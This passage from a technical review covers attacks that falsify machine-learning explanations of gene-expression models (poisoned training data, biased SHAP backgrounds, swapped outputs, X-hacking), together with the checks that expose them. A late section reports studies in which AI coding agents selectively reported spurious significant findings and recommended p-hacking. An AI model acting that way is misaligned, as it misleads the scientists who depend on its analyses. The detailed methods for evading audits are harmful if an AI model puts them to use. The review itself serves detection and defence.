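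Several retrained models would give a fairer comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains 19 models with different random seeds, using the supplier's stated procedure. If the supplied model was trained the same way, there is a 1 in 20 chance that a given gene scores lower in it than in all 19. The laboratory has to choose the gene in advance, because about 50 of every 1,000 genes would score lowest in the supplied model by chance. It could also average its own 19 models, and would then have little reason to use the supplied one. If someone had tampered with the training data, though, all 20 models would have learned from the same altered records and might all falsely implicate the same gene.

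## Experiments that alter the training or background data

An attacker can change a model's explanation without touching the model directly, by altering either the training data or the data used afterwards to compute the explanation. Altering the training data changes the model and the features it uses, whereas altering the explanation data leaves the model and its predictions unchanged. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek cites only three papers on attacks through the training data and five on attacks through the explanation data.

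### Altered records behind a partial-dependence plot

Partial dependence is a global explanation that shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. To find the value for women, the software sets sex to "female" in every record, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model on all the records and averages the outputs. For a feature c, a value z and N records, this gives

$$\mathrm{PD}_c(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_i \text{ with feature } c \text{ set to } z\big)$$

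The result also depends on the other columns, so altering them can change the apparent effect of sex even if the sex column is unchanged.

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, tested data poisoning on a public heart-disease data set with 13 features. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of records, and did not change it afterwards. In their scenario, an auditor wants to know whether the model's predictions depend on sex, and the developer supplies altered records for the check. One of their search methods needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the data set, adds small random changes, swaps columns between copies, and keeps the copies whose partial dependence plots come closest to the attacker's target.

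Changing three features other than sex produced one data set in which the partial dependence for sex was about 0.5, which hid the model's reliance on it, and another in which it was about 0.7, which would raise suspicion of bias. In a similar experiment, changing two features made the predicted outcome appear to rise with age in one version and fall in the other. Such a reversal could be especially damaging in biology, where it might lead researchers to look for the wrong mechanism.

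The altered data looked much like the original. The average Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, was 0.026 when the attack hid the effect of sex and 0.023 when it exaggerated it. If these averages include the ten features that stayed the same, the three altered features moved by about 0.11 and 0.10 on average. Somebody with the original data could compare those three columns, but Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor doesn't have it.

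The attack can change the shape of a plotted curve only if the model contains interactions between features. When a model adds up a separate function of each feature, altering the other columns just moves the whole curve up or down. In a test that pushed the curve for age as far from its original shape as possible, the mean squared change (in millionths) was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 451 for a support vector machine, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. Even the largest corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.03 in the average prediction, which could reverse a shallow trend but would hardly hide a strong one.

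Irrelevant features made the problem worse. When Baniecki and colleagues added eight columns of noise before training, the change for one neural network rose from 41 to 227 millionths. Gene-expression data can contain thousands of irrelevant features, so the problem may be worse in biology, although nobody has shown that the trend continues to that many features.

### How a SHAP score depends on the background average

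SHAP has a similar weakness, because a score is an average over the background data. If φ_i(x, z_j) is the score of feature i when only background record z_j supplies the missing values, the reported score is

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi_i(x,z_j)$$

where ω_j is the weight of record j and the weights add up to one. Whoever selects the background sample chooses these weights.

Suppose a model adds the levels of two genes, A and B. Half of the healthy samples have A = 4 and B = 0, and the other half have A = 0 and B = 4, so the model outputs 4 for all of them. A tumour sample has A = 4 and B = 4, so the model outputs 8. A gene's score is its level in the tumour minus its average level in the background.

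| Share of background samples with A = 4 | Average of A | Average of B | Score of A | Score of B | Average output for the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An analyst can therefore make gene A look irrelevant by choosing only healthy samples in which its expression is already high. Every sample is genuine, and a reader who checked only the model's outputs for the background would see the same number each time.

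### Choosing background records that pass a test

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, turned this into an attack. They imagine a company whose model gives two groups of people different average outputs. An auditor uses SHAP to find out how much of the difference comes from a sensitive feature, such as gender. For privacy, the company shares only 200 records from each group. It draws one sample honestly but picks the other, which serves as the background, by giving its real records unequal weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

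$$|\text{score of the sensitive feature}|+\lambda\times\text{distance between the chosen and full backgrounds}$$

The distance is how far, on average, the model's outputs for one background would have to move to match its outputs for the other. A larger λ makes the sample harder to detect but weakens the attack.

The auditor has the model's outputs for everybody in both groups, but not their other features, and runs two statistical tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of outputs, and the Wald test checks whether a sample's average output differs from the full average by more than chance would explain. On honest samples, the two tests together raised a false alarm between 3.8% and 5.0% of the time, as intended. The company runs the same tests in advance and keeps only weightings that the tests flag less than 10% of the time.

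Across 46 attacks, the sensitive feature's score fell by a median of about 90% on the COMPAS data and on a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and by about 50% on census income data and on Communities and Crime. In one example from the income data, gender moved from the most negative score to sixth place. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

The attack might be easier when the targeted feature is a gene's level rather than gender. The company's background records all came from one group, so the sensitive feature had the same value throughout. Its score could therefore change only through interactions with other features, and not at all in an additive model. A gene's level varies across the background records, so even a linear model is vulnerable, as the table shows.

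Hiding a group of related features seems harder. In a preliminary test on the income data, Laberge and colleagues tried to lower the scores of gender, relationship and marital status together. Two scores shrank considerably, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. The attack applies only to SHAP with marginal filling, and Laberge and colleagues left conditional filling for later work.

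### Checks on the background data

Publishing the background sample does little by itself. The company in this scenario gives the auditor its sample so that the auditor can run standard SHAP software and reproduce the false scores. Publication helps when readers also have the full data set, or at least a description of how the analyst drew the sample.

With the full data set, a reader can draw new random backgrounds and recompute the scores. In the two-gene example, a single healthy sample used as the background gives gene A a score of 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The average over 200 random samples has a standard error of 2/√200, or 0.14. About 95% of randomly drawn backgrounds of this size would give A a score between 1.7 and 2.3, so a reported score of zero would stand out.

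By the same calculation, an analyst who tried 1,000 random samples and kept the best would typically lower A's score only from 2 to about 1.5. Laberge and colleagues gave this brute-force search the same computing time as their own attack, between 30 and 180 seconds, and it reduced scores less than the attack did on every data set. The search could still change the order of two genes with nearly equal scores.

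Using the whole data set as the background removes the choice of sample. Some functions in the SHAP software draw 100 records at random from any larger background, so a small sample looks normal. The full calculation takes longer, roughly in proportion to the number of background records, but may be practical for models made of decision trees. Using the whole data set doesn't help if the supplier has already altered or selected it. It also doesn't determine which comparison is appropriate. Healthy tissue from the same organ and healthy tissue from the whole body can give different scores, and either could be a legitimate background.

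Outlier checks are better suited to finding invented records. An older attack on SHAP uses a genetic algorithm to alter background records, much like the one used on the heart-disease data. Laberge and colleagues found that some of the altered COMPAS records lay visibly outside the real data. On the two data sets with the most features, their output tests quickly detected the alteration. The tests flagged it less often on the income data, but there the attack lowered gender's score by at most about 15%, even after running for 2.5 hours. Laberge and colleagues' own attack uses only real records, so checking records one at a time would not reveal it.

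A stronger check would compare each feature's distribution in the sample with its distribution in the full data. In the two-gene example, it would show an average of 4 for gene A instead of 2. Laberge and colleagues could not include this check because their auditor never receives the full set of features. Scientists often have the full set, so the attack would probably be easier to detect in a laboratory than the failure of the output tests suggests.

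### Poisoned records and feature selection

Checking whether the top-ranked genes really drive the model's predictions would not expose false training data, because they do.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested Lasso and two related linear methods that biologists also use, ridge regression and the elastic net. Lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights, ridge regression penalises their squares, and the elastic net combines both penalties. The size of a feature's weight serves as its global score.

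The data described PDF files, some of them malicious, by how often each of 114 keywords appeared. The attacker added up to 75 false records to 300 real ones, adjusting each record step by step to increase the model's errors. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on the top 30 features with an index that corrects for chance:

$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Here r is the number of features that two lists share, k is the length of each list and d is the total number of features. Identical lists score 1. With k = 30 and d = 114, two random lists share about eight features and score 0.

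Lasso's index fell almost to zero when less than 5% of the training data, or about 15 records, was poisoned. Ridge regression was more stable, perhaps because it spreads weight over more features, which reduces the influence of any one record. An attacker who had a similar data set instead of the real training records did about as well.

This is strong evidence that a few records can destabilise a shortlist, but Xiao and colleagues compared their attack with randomly mislabelled records only when measuring prediction errors, not when measuring the shortlist's stability. Lasso often switches between correlated features anyway, so adding 15 harmless records might have caused some of the same instability. The attack also raised Lasso's error on clean test data from 2% to 20% at 20% poisoning, which a laboratory with trustworthy test data would notice.

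Later work gave the attacker control over individual features. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) assumes an attacker who sees the whole data set and can make limited changes to the measurements, the outcomes or both. For each feature, the attacker aims to shrink its weight, enlarge it or keep it the same. In a simulation with 30 records and 50 features, altering only the outcomes was enough to suppress one chosen feature and promote another, with almost no effect on the rest.

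They also attacked a real data set that resembles laboratory data, with light spectra of 60 gasoline samples at 401 wavelengths. Lasso used the spectra to predict each sample's octane rating. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths, left two others nearly unchanged, and gave weight to two that Lasso had originally ignored. However, the share of variation the model explained in the test samples fell from 0.979 to 0.694, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could plant a false wavelength without being noticed.

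### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker who contributes records to a shared database may not know what the other records contain. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) study attackers who add false training records to change which features Lasso selects. They prove that, for some data distributions, an attacker who sees the other records first is stronger than one who knows only the distribution the records come from. As motivation, they describe a drug company that wants an irrelevant feature to appear to contribute to a disease so that it can advertise a medicine.

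A simplified case shows where the advantage comes from. If the features are uncorrelated and all variables have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, Lasso keeps gene j only when

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{ij}\,y_i\right|>\lambda$$

where x_ij is the gene's level in patient i, y_i is the patient's outcome, and the penalty is scaled so that λ is the threshold. Suppose there are 100 patients, 1,000 irrelevant genes and a threshold of 0.3. By chance alone, about four of the genes will have averages between 0.27 and 0.3 in absolute value. An attacker who can see the data picks one at 0.27 and adds a single patient whose gene level and outcome are both two standard deviations above the mean. The average rises to (27 + 4)/101, or 0.307, and Lasso selects the gene. An attacker who can't see the data has to assume an average of about zero and needs nine such patients.

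Deng and colleagues suggest keeping training data secret as a defence. In some of their experiments, even an attacker who knew 20% of the records gained little. Xiao and colleagues' attacker succeeded without seeing the real training data, but that attacker wanted to cause as much damage as possible and could add many records, so knowing which features were close to the threshold probably mattered less. Other researchers need the data to check a scientific result, so a laboratory could keep the records private while collecting them and publish them afterwards.

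### Reassigning a model's outputs

Some attackers cannot alter the model or its data but handle the predictions before they reach the reader. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, June 2026) describes attacks that swap predictions between people. The attacker sorts everyone by predicted score and goes down the list. Where a member of one group is directly above a member of the other, the attacker may swap the two people, so that each gets the other's score. Repeating this gradually weakens the link between group and score. The attacker needs to know each person's group but no other features.

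In a diabetes data set with 520 patients, the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions went from 0.47 to −0.01 after ten passes through the list, with a 25% chance of each swap. Khan and Khan report that the SHAP value for gender was "effectively zero" afterwards, but they show this only in charts.

The attack was less reliable than this example suggests. In the same run, the average of the differences between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates went from 0.03 to −0.26, so checking this measure too would have exposed a problem. On credit data with a neural network, the difference in positive predictions moved further from zero in five of the six reported settings.

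Swapping also changes individual people's predictions but leaves the overall list of scores the same. A test on the distribution of all outputs would therefore find nothing, but a laboratory that could rerun the model on a few records would discover the swaps. A laboratory with the true diagnoses might notice a loss of accuracy, which Khan and Khan do not report. Explaining the predictions already made, as Rawal and colleagues' Rule of Thumb does, would offer no protection, because the explanations would be based on the false predictions.

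### An attack on gene-expression predictions

*FIMBA* (Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi, 2024), one of the few attacks on gene-expression models, aims to lower a classifier's accuracy rather than manipulate its explanations. It was tested on classifiers that separate cancerous from normal samples and others that detect COVID-19. The attack uses SHAP to find the genes that matter most to each classifier, then moves their values most of the way towards those in a similar record that the classifier got wrong. Accuracy fell, and it fell rapidly once the attack altered more than about 400 genes.

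This shows that somebody can use an explanation to attack a genomic model's predictions. SHAP guided the attack and the predictions were the target, so the result is not evidence that anybody falsified the explanation. If anything, the attack works best when SHAP correctly identifies the genes that the model uses. The comparison with random changes can't confirm that SHAP identified them correctly, because the random version chose both the genes and their new values differently.

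The study is more informative about detection. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi treated the expression values as a signal and compared its frequency spectrum before and after the attack, using a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match. On the cancer data, random changes scored about 0.004 and were easy to spot, while the main attack scored between 0.89 and 0.91. A check for unnatural-looking data can therefore miss changes that imitate real records, and an attack on explanations could imitate them too.

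They also trained a network to generate false expression records, and they warn that an attacker could upload these to public databases, where researchers or AI research agents might download them. They measured how closely the false records resembled real ones, but did not test whether training on the false ones would change which genes a model selects.

### Checks on training data

Researchers have rarely tested defences against the attacks on training data and outputs. Li, Lai and Cui tested no defence against their attack on Lasso, and Khan and Khan tested none against reassigned outputs. Baniecki and colleagues tested none against altered partial-dependence data, although they mention averaging several explanations as a possible defence. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, ridge regression reduced the damage from poisoned records, but it also kept more features, which makes the shortlist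 longer and less useful.

Removing outliers would catch only crude poisoning. The single false patient in the Lasso example is two standard deviations above the mean on two variables, and a data set of 100 real patients would contain several values that extreme for every gene. A laboratory could instead leave out one contributor's records at a time and see which genes drop off the list. This would expose the attacker who added nine patients, because without them the gene's average returns to about zero. It would be less conclusive against the attacker who added one, because leaving out any of several real patients would also drop the gene from the list. The laboratory would learn that the selection is fragile but could not identify the cause.

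Repeating the analysis on data from an independent source is the most convincing check. A gene that made the list because of one supplier's false records should have no advantage in samples that the supplier never handled. However, many studies combine public data sets, and two collections that share a contributor or processing pipeline may contain the same false records.

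## Experiments in which the analyst searches for a model with the wanted explanation

An analyst can also mislead readers with genuine records and honestly trained models, by training many and publishing the one with the wanted explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports only the significant results. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold is 64%.

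X-hacking can be harder to expose than p-hacking. A p-hacked finding is often a product of noise, so it tends to disappear in fresh data, whereas an X-hacked explanation correctly describes a model that predicts well. Suppose an analyst moves gene A to the top of the ranking by choosing a data-preparation step that discards its near-duplicate, gene B. Repeating the same steps on new patients would probably put gene A at the top again, so a replication has to vary the analysis as well as the patients.

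### Cherry-picking and directed search

The analyst searches the Rashomon set of models that predict about equally well, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Sharma and colleagues define the set by a baseline model. Any model at least as accurate as the baseline counts as "defensible", because the analyst could justify it to a reviewer. If b is the baseline's accuracy and t is its top-ranked feature, an analyst who wants to dismiss t needs a model from

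$$\{m:\ \text{accuracy}(m)\ge b\ \text{ and }\ \text{rank}_m(t)>3\}$$

The easier way to find a model with the wanted explanation is to cherry-pick it. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, optimizing only for accuracy. The analyst then computes SHAP scores for the resulting models and picks one whose scores support the argument.

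In a directed search, the software pursues the explanation as well. Sharma and colleagues had it maximise accuracy and minimise the average absolute SHAP score of the targeted feature. The analyst chooses from the models on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other model beats on one goal without losing on the other. They also describe a version with a single goal. For a feature whose SHAP value is positive in the most accurate model, the software would maximise

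$$\text{accuracy}-\lambda\times\text{SHAP value}-\mu\times\text{obviousness}$$

where obviousness measures how suspicious the analysis would look, and λ and μ set the weight of each term. With λ at 0.2 and equally inconspicuous analyses, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a SHAP value of 1 scores 0.70. One with an accuracy of 0.75 and a SHAP value of −0.5 scores 0.85, so the search would prefer the less accurate model that reverses the effect.

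### Results on 23 data sets

Sharma and colleagues used 23 public tabular data sets, each with a yes-or-no outcome and between 4 and 1,776 features. Their baseline was a random forest with the software's default settings. For cherry-picking, they ran a standard AutoML program for one hour per data set and computed SHAP scores on 100 held-out records, using 50 background records.

In about a third of the data sets, the program found no model that was both more accurate than the baseline random forest and ranked the forest's top feature below third place. In a similar share, almost every more accurate model ranked that feature below third. The random forest is the exception in those data sets, and even an honest analyst would probably have reported a different feature.

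An analyst may also want to reverse the direction of an effect. Sharma and colleagues measured direction by fitting a straight line to each feature's SHAP scores plotted against its values. In data on cardiac disease, the importance of the baseline's top three features changed little from model to model, but some models more accurate than the baseline reversed the apparent effect of height. An analyst could have used one of these models to argue that being tall protects against cardiac disease, and omitted the models that showed a positive effect or none. Each line was fitted to only 100 records, so the sign of a shallow slope may be partly due to chance.

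Directed search was much faster. Within an hour, it found a suitable model for the top feature of 15 data sets, with a median time of 47 seconds. For 14 of them, it took less than six minutes. It took 24 seconds on the cardiac data, where the top feature had seemed hard to displace. The team used up to 292 processors, so a 47-second search would take at most about four hours on a single processor, which is still feasible on a laptop.

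Two of the reported speed-ups are less informative than they sound. Sharma and colleagues describe directed search as ten times faster than cherry-picking, but they compare its first success with the full hour they gave the AutoML program. They also describe Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next settings, as three times faster than random sampling. For most features, it reached random sampling's lowest SHAP score three hours sooner on average, but a three-hour lead is a threefold speed-up only if random sampling took 4.5 hours.

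Directed search did not succeed quickly on eight data sets, including the two with the most features (500 and 1,776). These two are the closest to a gene-expression table in number of features, so there is only weak evidence that directed search works quickly on such data. The failures may be partly due to slow computation, since SHAP takes longer to estimate well when there are many features.

In a longer test, Sharma and colleagues ran both kinds of optimiser for 12 hours on the top four features of every data set, 92 features in all. For 20 features, neither optimiser found a defensible model, which the team took as a sign that these features are robust to X-hacking. But the literal result is that no model matched the baseline's accuracy, which is better evidence of how hard the forest was to match than of whether accurate models need those features.

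Sharma and colleagues report no real case of X-hacking. Their experiments show that an analyst could do it with ordinary software, but do not measure how often this happens.

### Was the baseline too easy to beat?

In many applications an untuned random forest is easy to beat, so using its accuracy as the threshold makes the Rashomon set larger. If the forest is 80% accurate and the best available model reaches 88%, a model with 81% counts as defensible, even though a good reviewer would ask why the analyst did not use the better one. The set can then contain models that predict quite differently, so they predict "about equally well" only in a loose sense.

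The team held out 20% of each data set for testing. On 150 test records, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a model whose true accuracy is slightly below the baseline's can easily score higher by chance. Comparing many models on the same records makes this more likely.

The criticism casts more doubt on the reported numbers than on the argument. Published studies don't always use the best model, and reviewers usually see only the one the analyst reports. The unsuccessful searches also suggest that the forest performed comparatively well on some data. A stricter experiment would keep only models within, say, one percentage point of the best one found, and repeat the comparison on several test sets. This would probably leave fewer data sets open to manipulation, but those with duplicated features, such as the two identical genes discussed earlier, would still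 be vulnerable.

### Are independent features safe?

Sharma and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to redundancy. They simulated two features that measured the same quantity, with different amounts of noise, and had the software evaluate 50 models. Without noise, SHAP credit could move from one feature to the other without reducing accuracy. The more independent noise each feature had, the more accuracy fell when credit moved. They conclude, from simulations rather than a proof, that nobody can manipulate the SHAP values without changing the accuracy if all features are independent.

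The claim is nearly right when the model predicts a number and the analyst measures squared error. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of one, moving a linear model's weight by Δ from its best value adds Δ² to the mean squared error, because no other feature can compensate. Removing a gene with a weight of 0.3 adds 0.09. But swapping two genes' weights of 0.30 and 0.29 adds only 0.0002, so an analyst can still reorder genes of similar importance with almost no increase in error.

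The claim does not always hold for classification accuracy, the measure Sharma and colleagues used. Suppose genes A and B are each active in half the patients, independently of each other, so each row below covers a quarter of the patients.

| Gene A | Gene B | Share of patients who are ill | Prediction using only A | Prediction using only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 90% | Ill | Ill |
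| Active | Inactive | 50% | Ill | Healthy |
| Inactive | Active | 50% | Healthy | Ill |
| Inactive | Inactive | 10% | Healthy | Healthy |

Both models are right for 90% of patients in the first and last rows and 50% in the middle rows, so each is 70% accurate overall. No model can do better, yet the explanations attribute one model's predictions entirely to gene A and the other's entirely to gene B.

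An exact tie like this is contrived, but near-ties are common in small studies. If 52% of patients with only A active were ill, and 48% of those with only B active, the two models would score 71% and 69%, a gap that a small test set could not reliably detect. Comparing models by their predicted probabilities leaves less room for X-hacking than counting correct labels. In the original example, the best model with a single gene has a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a model that uses both genes.

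### When an AI agent does the searching

AutoML software takes the explanation into account only if it is configured to. A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, chooses what to try and what to report. Several experiments in 2026 examined whether such agents search selectively. These experiments used regressions and p-values rather than feature attributions, so they are relevant to X-hacking only by analogy.

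Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, none of which the programme affected. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the data sets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. A test chosen in advance would have produced a significant result in about 5%.

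The statistical methods were sound. In a related simulation, Luna's analysis programs gave significant results on only 4.1% to 5.9% of new data sets without effects. The problem was choosing an analysis after seeing the results. The request for something compelling encourages this, but a busy scientist might plausibly make it.

Many of the agents adjusted for the number of tests they had run, but none of them returned the adjusted p-value as the main finding. Their behaviour also varied with the task. When Gunsilius and colleagues supplied data from a well-known study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result, Sonnet chose the same analysis about equally often whether or not it looked significant. It wrote that picking the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. Sonnet had reported false findings in most of the simulated trials, so restraint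 on one task is poor evidence of restraint on another.

Telling an agent what to believe seems to matter less than it used to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. The two sides' results were almost identical in the first round but diverged as the agents explored, and the choice of final model widened the gap. Of the 160 reported analyses, 86% passed another AI model's check for major errors. In a sample of 40, a majority of human reviewers passed 31, so a methods review would have missed most of the selective reporting.

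Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of this experiment and closely reproduced the result with Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, however, no agent reported a significant result in line with its assigned belief. Yet GPT-6-Luna reported false findings in 98% of the simulated trials, so newer models may resist a stated opinion and still search for a striking result.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had two agents examine whether immigration reduces support for social policies, with 20 runs each per condition. When the team explicitly told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code reported support for it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 5, up from 3. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to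 26.0%, so it mostly drew different conclusions from similar estimates. The equivalent with feature attributions would be to compute an ordinary ranking and then describe the eighth-ranked gene as a key driver of the disease.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) also provides some evidence from everyday use. It describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Some staff asked whether they could justify dropping a particular date. This confirms that people make such requests and that agents sometimes comply, but the paper doesn't report how often.

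### Comparing the reported explanation with the alternatives

A reviewer with the raw data can run a search too. Sharma and colleagues propose an explanation histogram, which shows how a feature's SHAP score, or the slope of its effect, varies across many reasonable analyses. The reviewer then marks the published value on the histogram. If height has a positive slope in 990 of 1,000 accurate models but a steep negative one in the published model, the author needs to justify the difference.

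An honest analyst can land in the tail by chance or have a good reason for using an uncommon method, so an unusual value doesn't prove misconduct. The histogram is also worst at detecting X-hacking when X-hacking is easiest. If the explanations of half of all accurate models point to gene A and the other half point to gene B, an analyst can report either gene without it looking unusual. Even so, the histogram shows readers that the data don't determine which gene to credit, which is more useful than knowing whether the analyst cheated.

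Miao and colleagues automated a similar comparison. They had agents with opposing and neutral views produce thousands of analyses, removed those with major errors, and defined the m-value of a reported result as

$$m=2\times\min(\text{share of analyses at or below it},\ \text{share at or above it})$$

For the effect of immigration on support for welfare, this cost about $100 and left 4,392 analyses, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. Among analyses by human research teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn at random from the same set. Some of this excess may not come from teams choosing analyses for their results, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had not tried.

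Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on who supplies the alternatives. Adding agents with extreme views could make an extreme report look typical without any change to the data or the report. An explanation histogram has the same weakness, because whoever chooses the AutoML settings decides which explanations look normal.

Their own method examines the selection directly. They rerun the agent many times on random subsamples of the data, and count how often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks at least as significant as it originally did (a₁) and when it looks less significant (a₀). If the original p-value is p, the corrected one is

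$$\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}$$

In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.0252. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, and adjusting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.0433. In the simulated trials without effects, the full procedure, which also accounts for the limited number of reruns, cut Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%. The procedure used 640 reruns per analysis.

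An AutoML search can also be rerun, so a laboratory could check whether it keeps choosing the same model when a favoured gene ranks lower. The correction would not apply directly, because it starts from a valid p-value and a SHAP ranking doesn't provide one.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publicly recording the analysis plan before seeing the results. Sharma and colleagues think preregistration could help if the plan covers all the models and settings that the AutoML software may try. DFKI's *ICML 2025* (2025), a press release from the institute where they work, also recommends publishing the full search space, including the data preparation and performance measures.

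A plan for ranking genes would have to fix at least the data split, the rule for choosing a model, the random seeds, the attribution method, the background data and the length of the shortlist. "We will use AutoML and report SHAP values" would rule out almost nothing. Analysts who commit to reporting the average ranking of the ten most accurate models could not choose a model by its explanation, provided that they had not already tried the plan on the same data. Such earlier trials are hard to rule out when the data sets are public.

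The experiment of Alizadeh and colleagues illustrates that a rule for what counts as support offers little protection if it is written after the analyst learns which answer is wanted. Under the neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated such a rule, and none of those 11 runs reported support for the hypothesis. Under the instruction to favour the hypothesis, only 8 plans stated one. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to the missing rules, but their counts imply that at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also reported support. The agent wrote those 8 rules after learning which answer the user wanted.

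### Importance over all good models

An analyst can report how important a feature is across the entire Rashomon set, rather than trying to control which model is chosen. Model class reliance, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici introduced in 2019, is the range between a feature's lowest and highest importance among all good models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) explains that a feature is important to every good model if its lowest importance is high, and unimportant to all of them if its highest importance is low.

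Suppose genes A, B and C each have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C is independent of both. The outcome is 0.5A + 0.5B + C plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. For models of the form cA + (1 − c)B + wC, the mean squared error is

$$0.5+0.2\,(c-0.5)^2+(w-1)^2$$

A gene's importance is the rise in this error when the analyst shuffles the gene's values among the patients. It equals 0.1c + 1.8c² for gene A, 0.1(1 − c) + 1.8(1 − c)² for gene B, and 2w for gene C. If a good model is one whose error is within 10% of the minimum, or at most 0.55, then c can range from 0 to 1 and w from 0.78 to 1.22.

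| Gene | Lowest importance in a good model | Importance in the best model | Highest importance in a good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.55 | 2 | 2.45 |

Someone X-hacking these data could publish a model in which gene A has an importance of 0 or one in which its importance is 1.9. Reporting the range reveals both possibilities and shows that every good model relies on gene C.

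Every good model needs at least one of A and B, because A's importance is zero only when B's is 1.9. A reader who sees only the separate ranges could wrongly conclude that both are dispensable. Dong and Rudin's *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) describes the importance of all the features jointly. Each good model is one point in the cloud, so a plot of A against B would show that the importance of one rises as the other's falls. A laboratory therefore has reason to test the two genes together.

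The tolerance also affects the conclusion. If a good model must have an error within 1% of the minimum, gene A's range shrinks to between 0.24 and 0.85, and A looks important in every good model. An analyst can also X-hack by choosing the tolerance after seeing the ranges, so a preregistered plan should specify the tolerance too.

A feature's range of importance across good models can also change with the sample. In an example from *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly and colleagues found a range of −0.1 to 0.33 for one feature, which suggests that some good models don't need it. After they resampled the same data, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it. They propose repeating the calculation on many resampled versions of the data and reporting the distribution of importance across all the good models found. This protects against reading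 too much into one sample, and it would also stop an analyst from choosing a convenient one.

Finding every good model is possible only for fairly simple types. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* lists all the good trees, or samples from them if there are too many. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) covers models that add up a separate function of each feature. For these models, finding the lower end of the range is a routine optimisation problem, and finding the upper end is harder. AutoML software mixes many types of model with different ways of preparing the data, and a range computed for small trees does not cover the rest. An analyst can therefore still choose the type of model whose range looks best, although this gives far fewer options than choosing among thousands of individual models.

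## Simulations with a known answer: errors without an attacker, and statistical control

Nobody knows which genes matter in real tumour data, so a laboratory can't measure how often an analysis without tampering selects irrelevant ones. Without that error rate, it can't judge whether somebody put an irrelevant gene on its shortlist or the attribution method made an ordinary mistake. Researchers can measure the rate in a simulation, because they decide which genes drive the outcome when they write the program that generates the data.

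### Simulated gene expression

*Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2023) begins with real data. The team trained classifiers to recognise 33 types of cancer from 9,680 samples with 16,335 genes each, and logistic regression reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. The 49 genes that integrated gradients ranked highest for a sample were enough for a correct prediction. Yet the team had to remove the top 817 before the predictions suffered, and any 800 genes picked at random also gave good accuracy. Because the genes are so redundant, accuracy is almost no help in deciding which shortlist is right.

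They then simulated data by adapting a method for modelling documents as mixtures of topics, with pathways (groups of genes that work together) in place of topics and genes in place of words. Each of the 33 classes has 37 overactive pathways containing about 370 genes in total. To create a sample, the program draws a random mixture of pathways that favours the class's 37, then draws gene readings from that mixture. They generated 9,900 samples with 15,000 genes.

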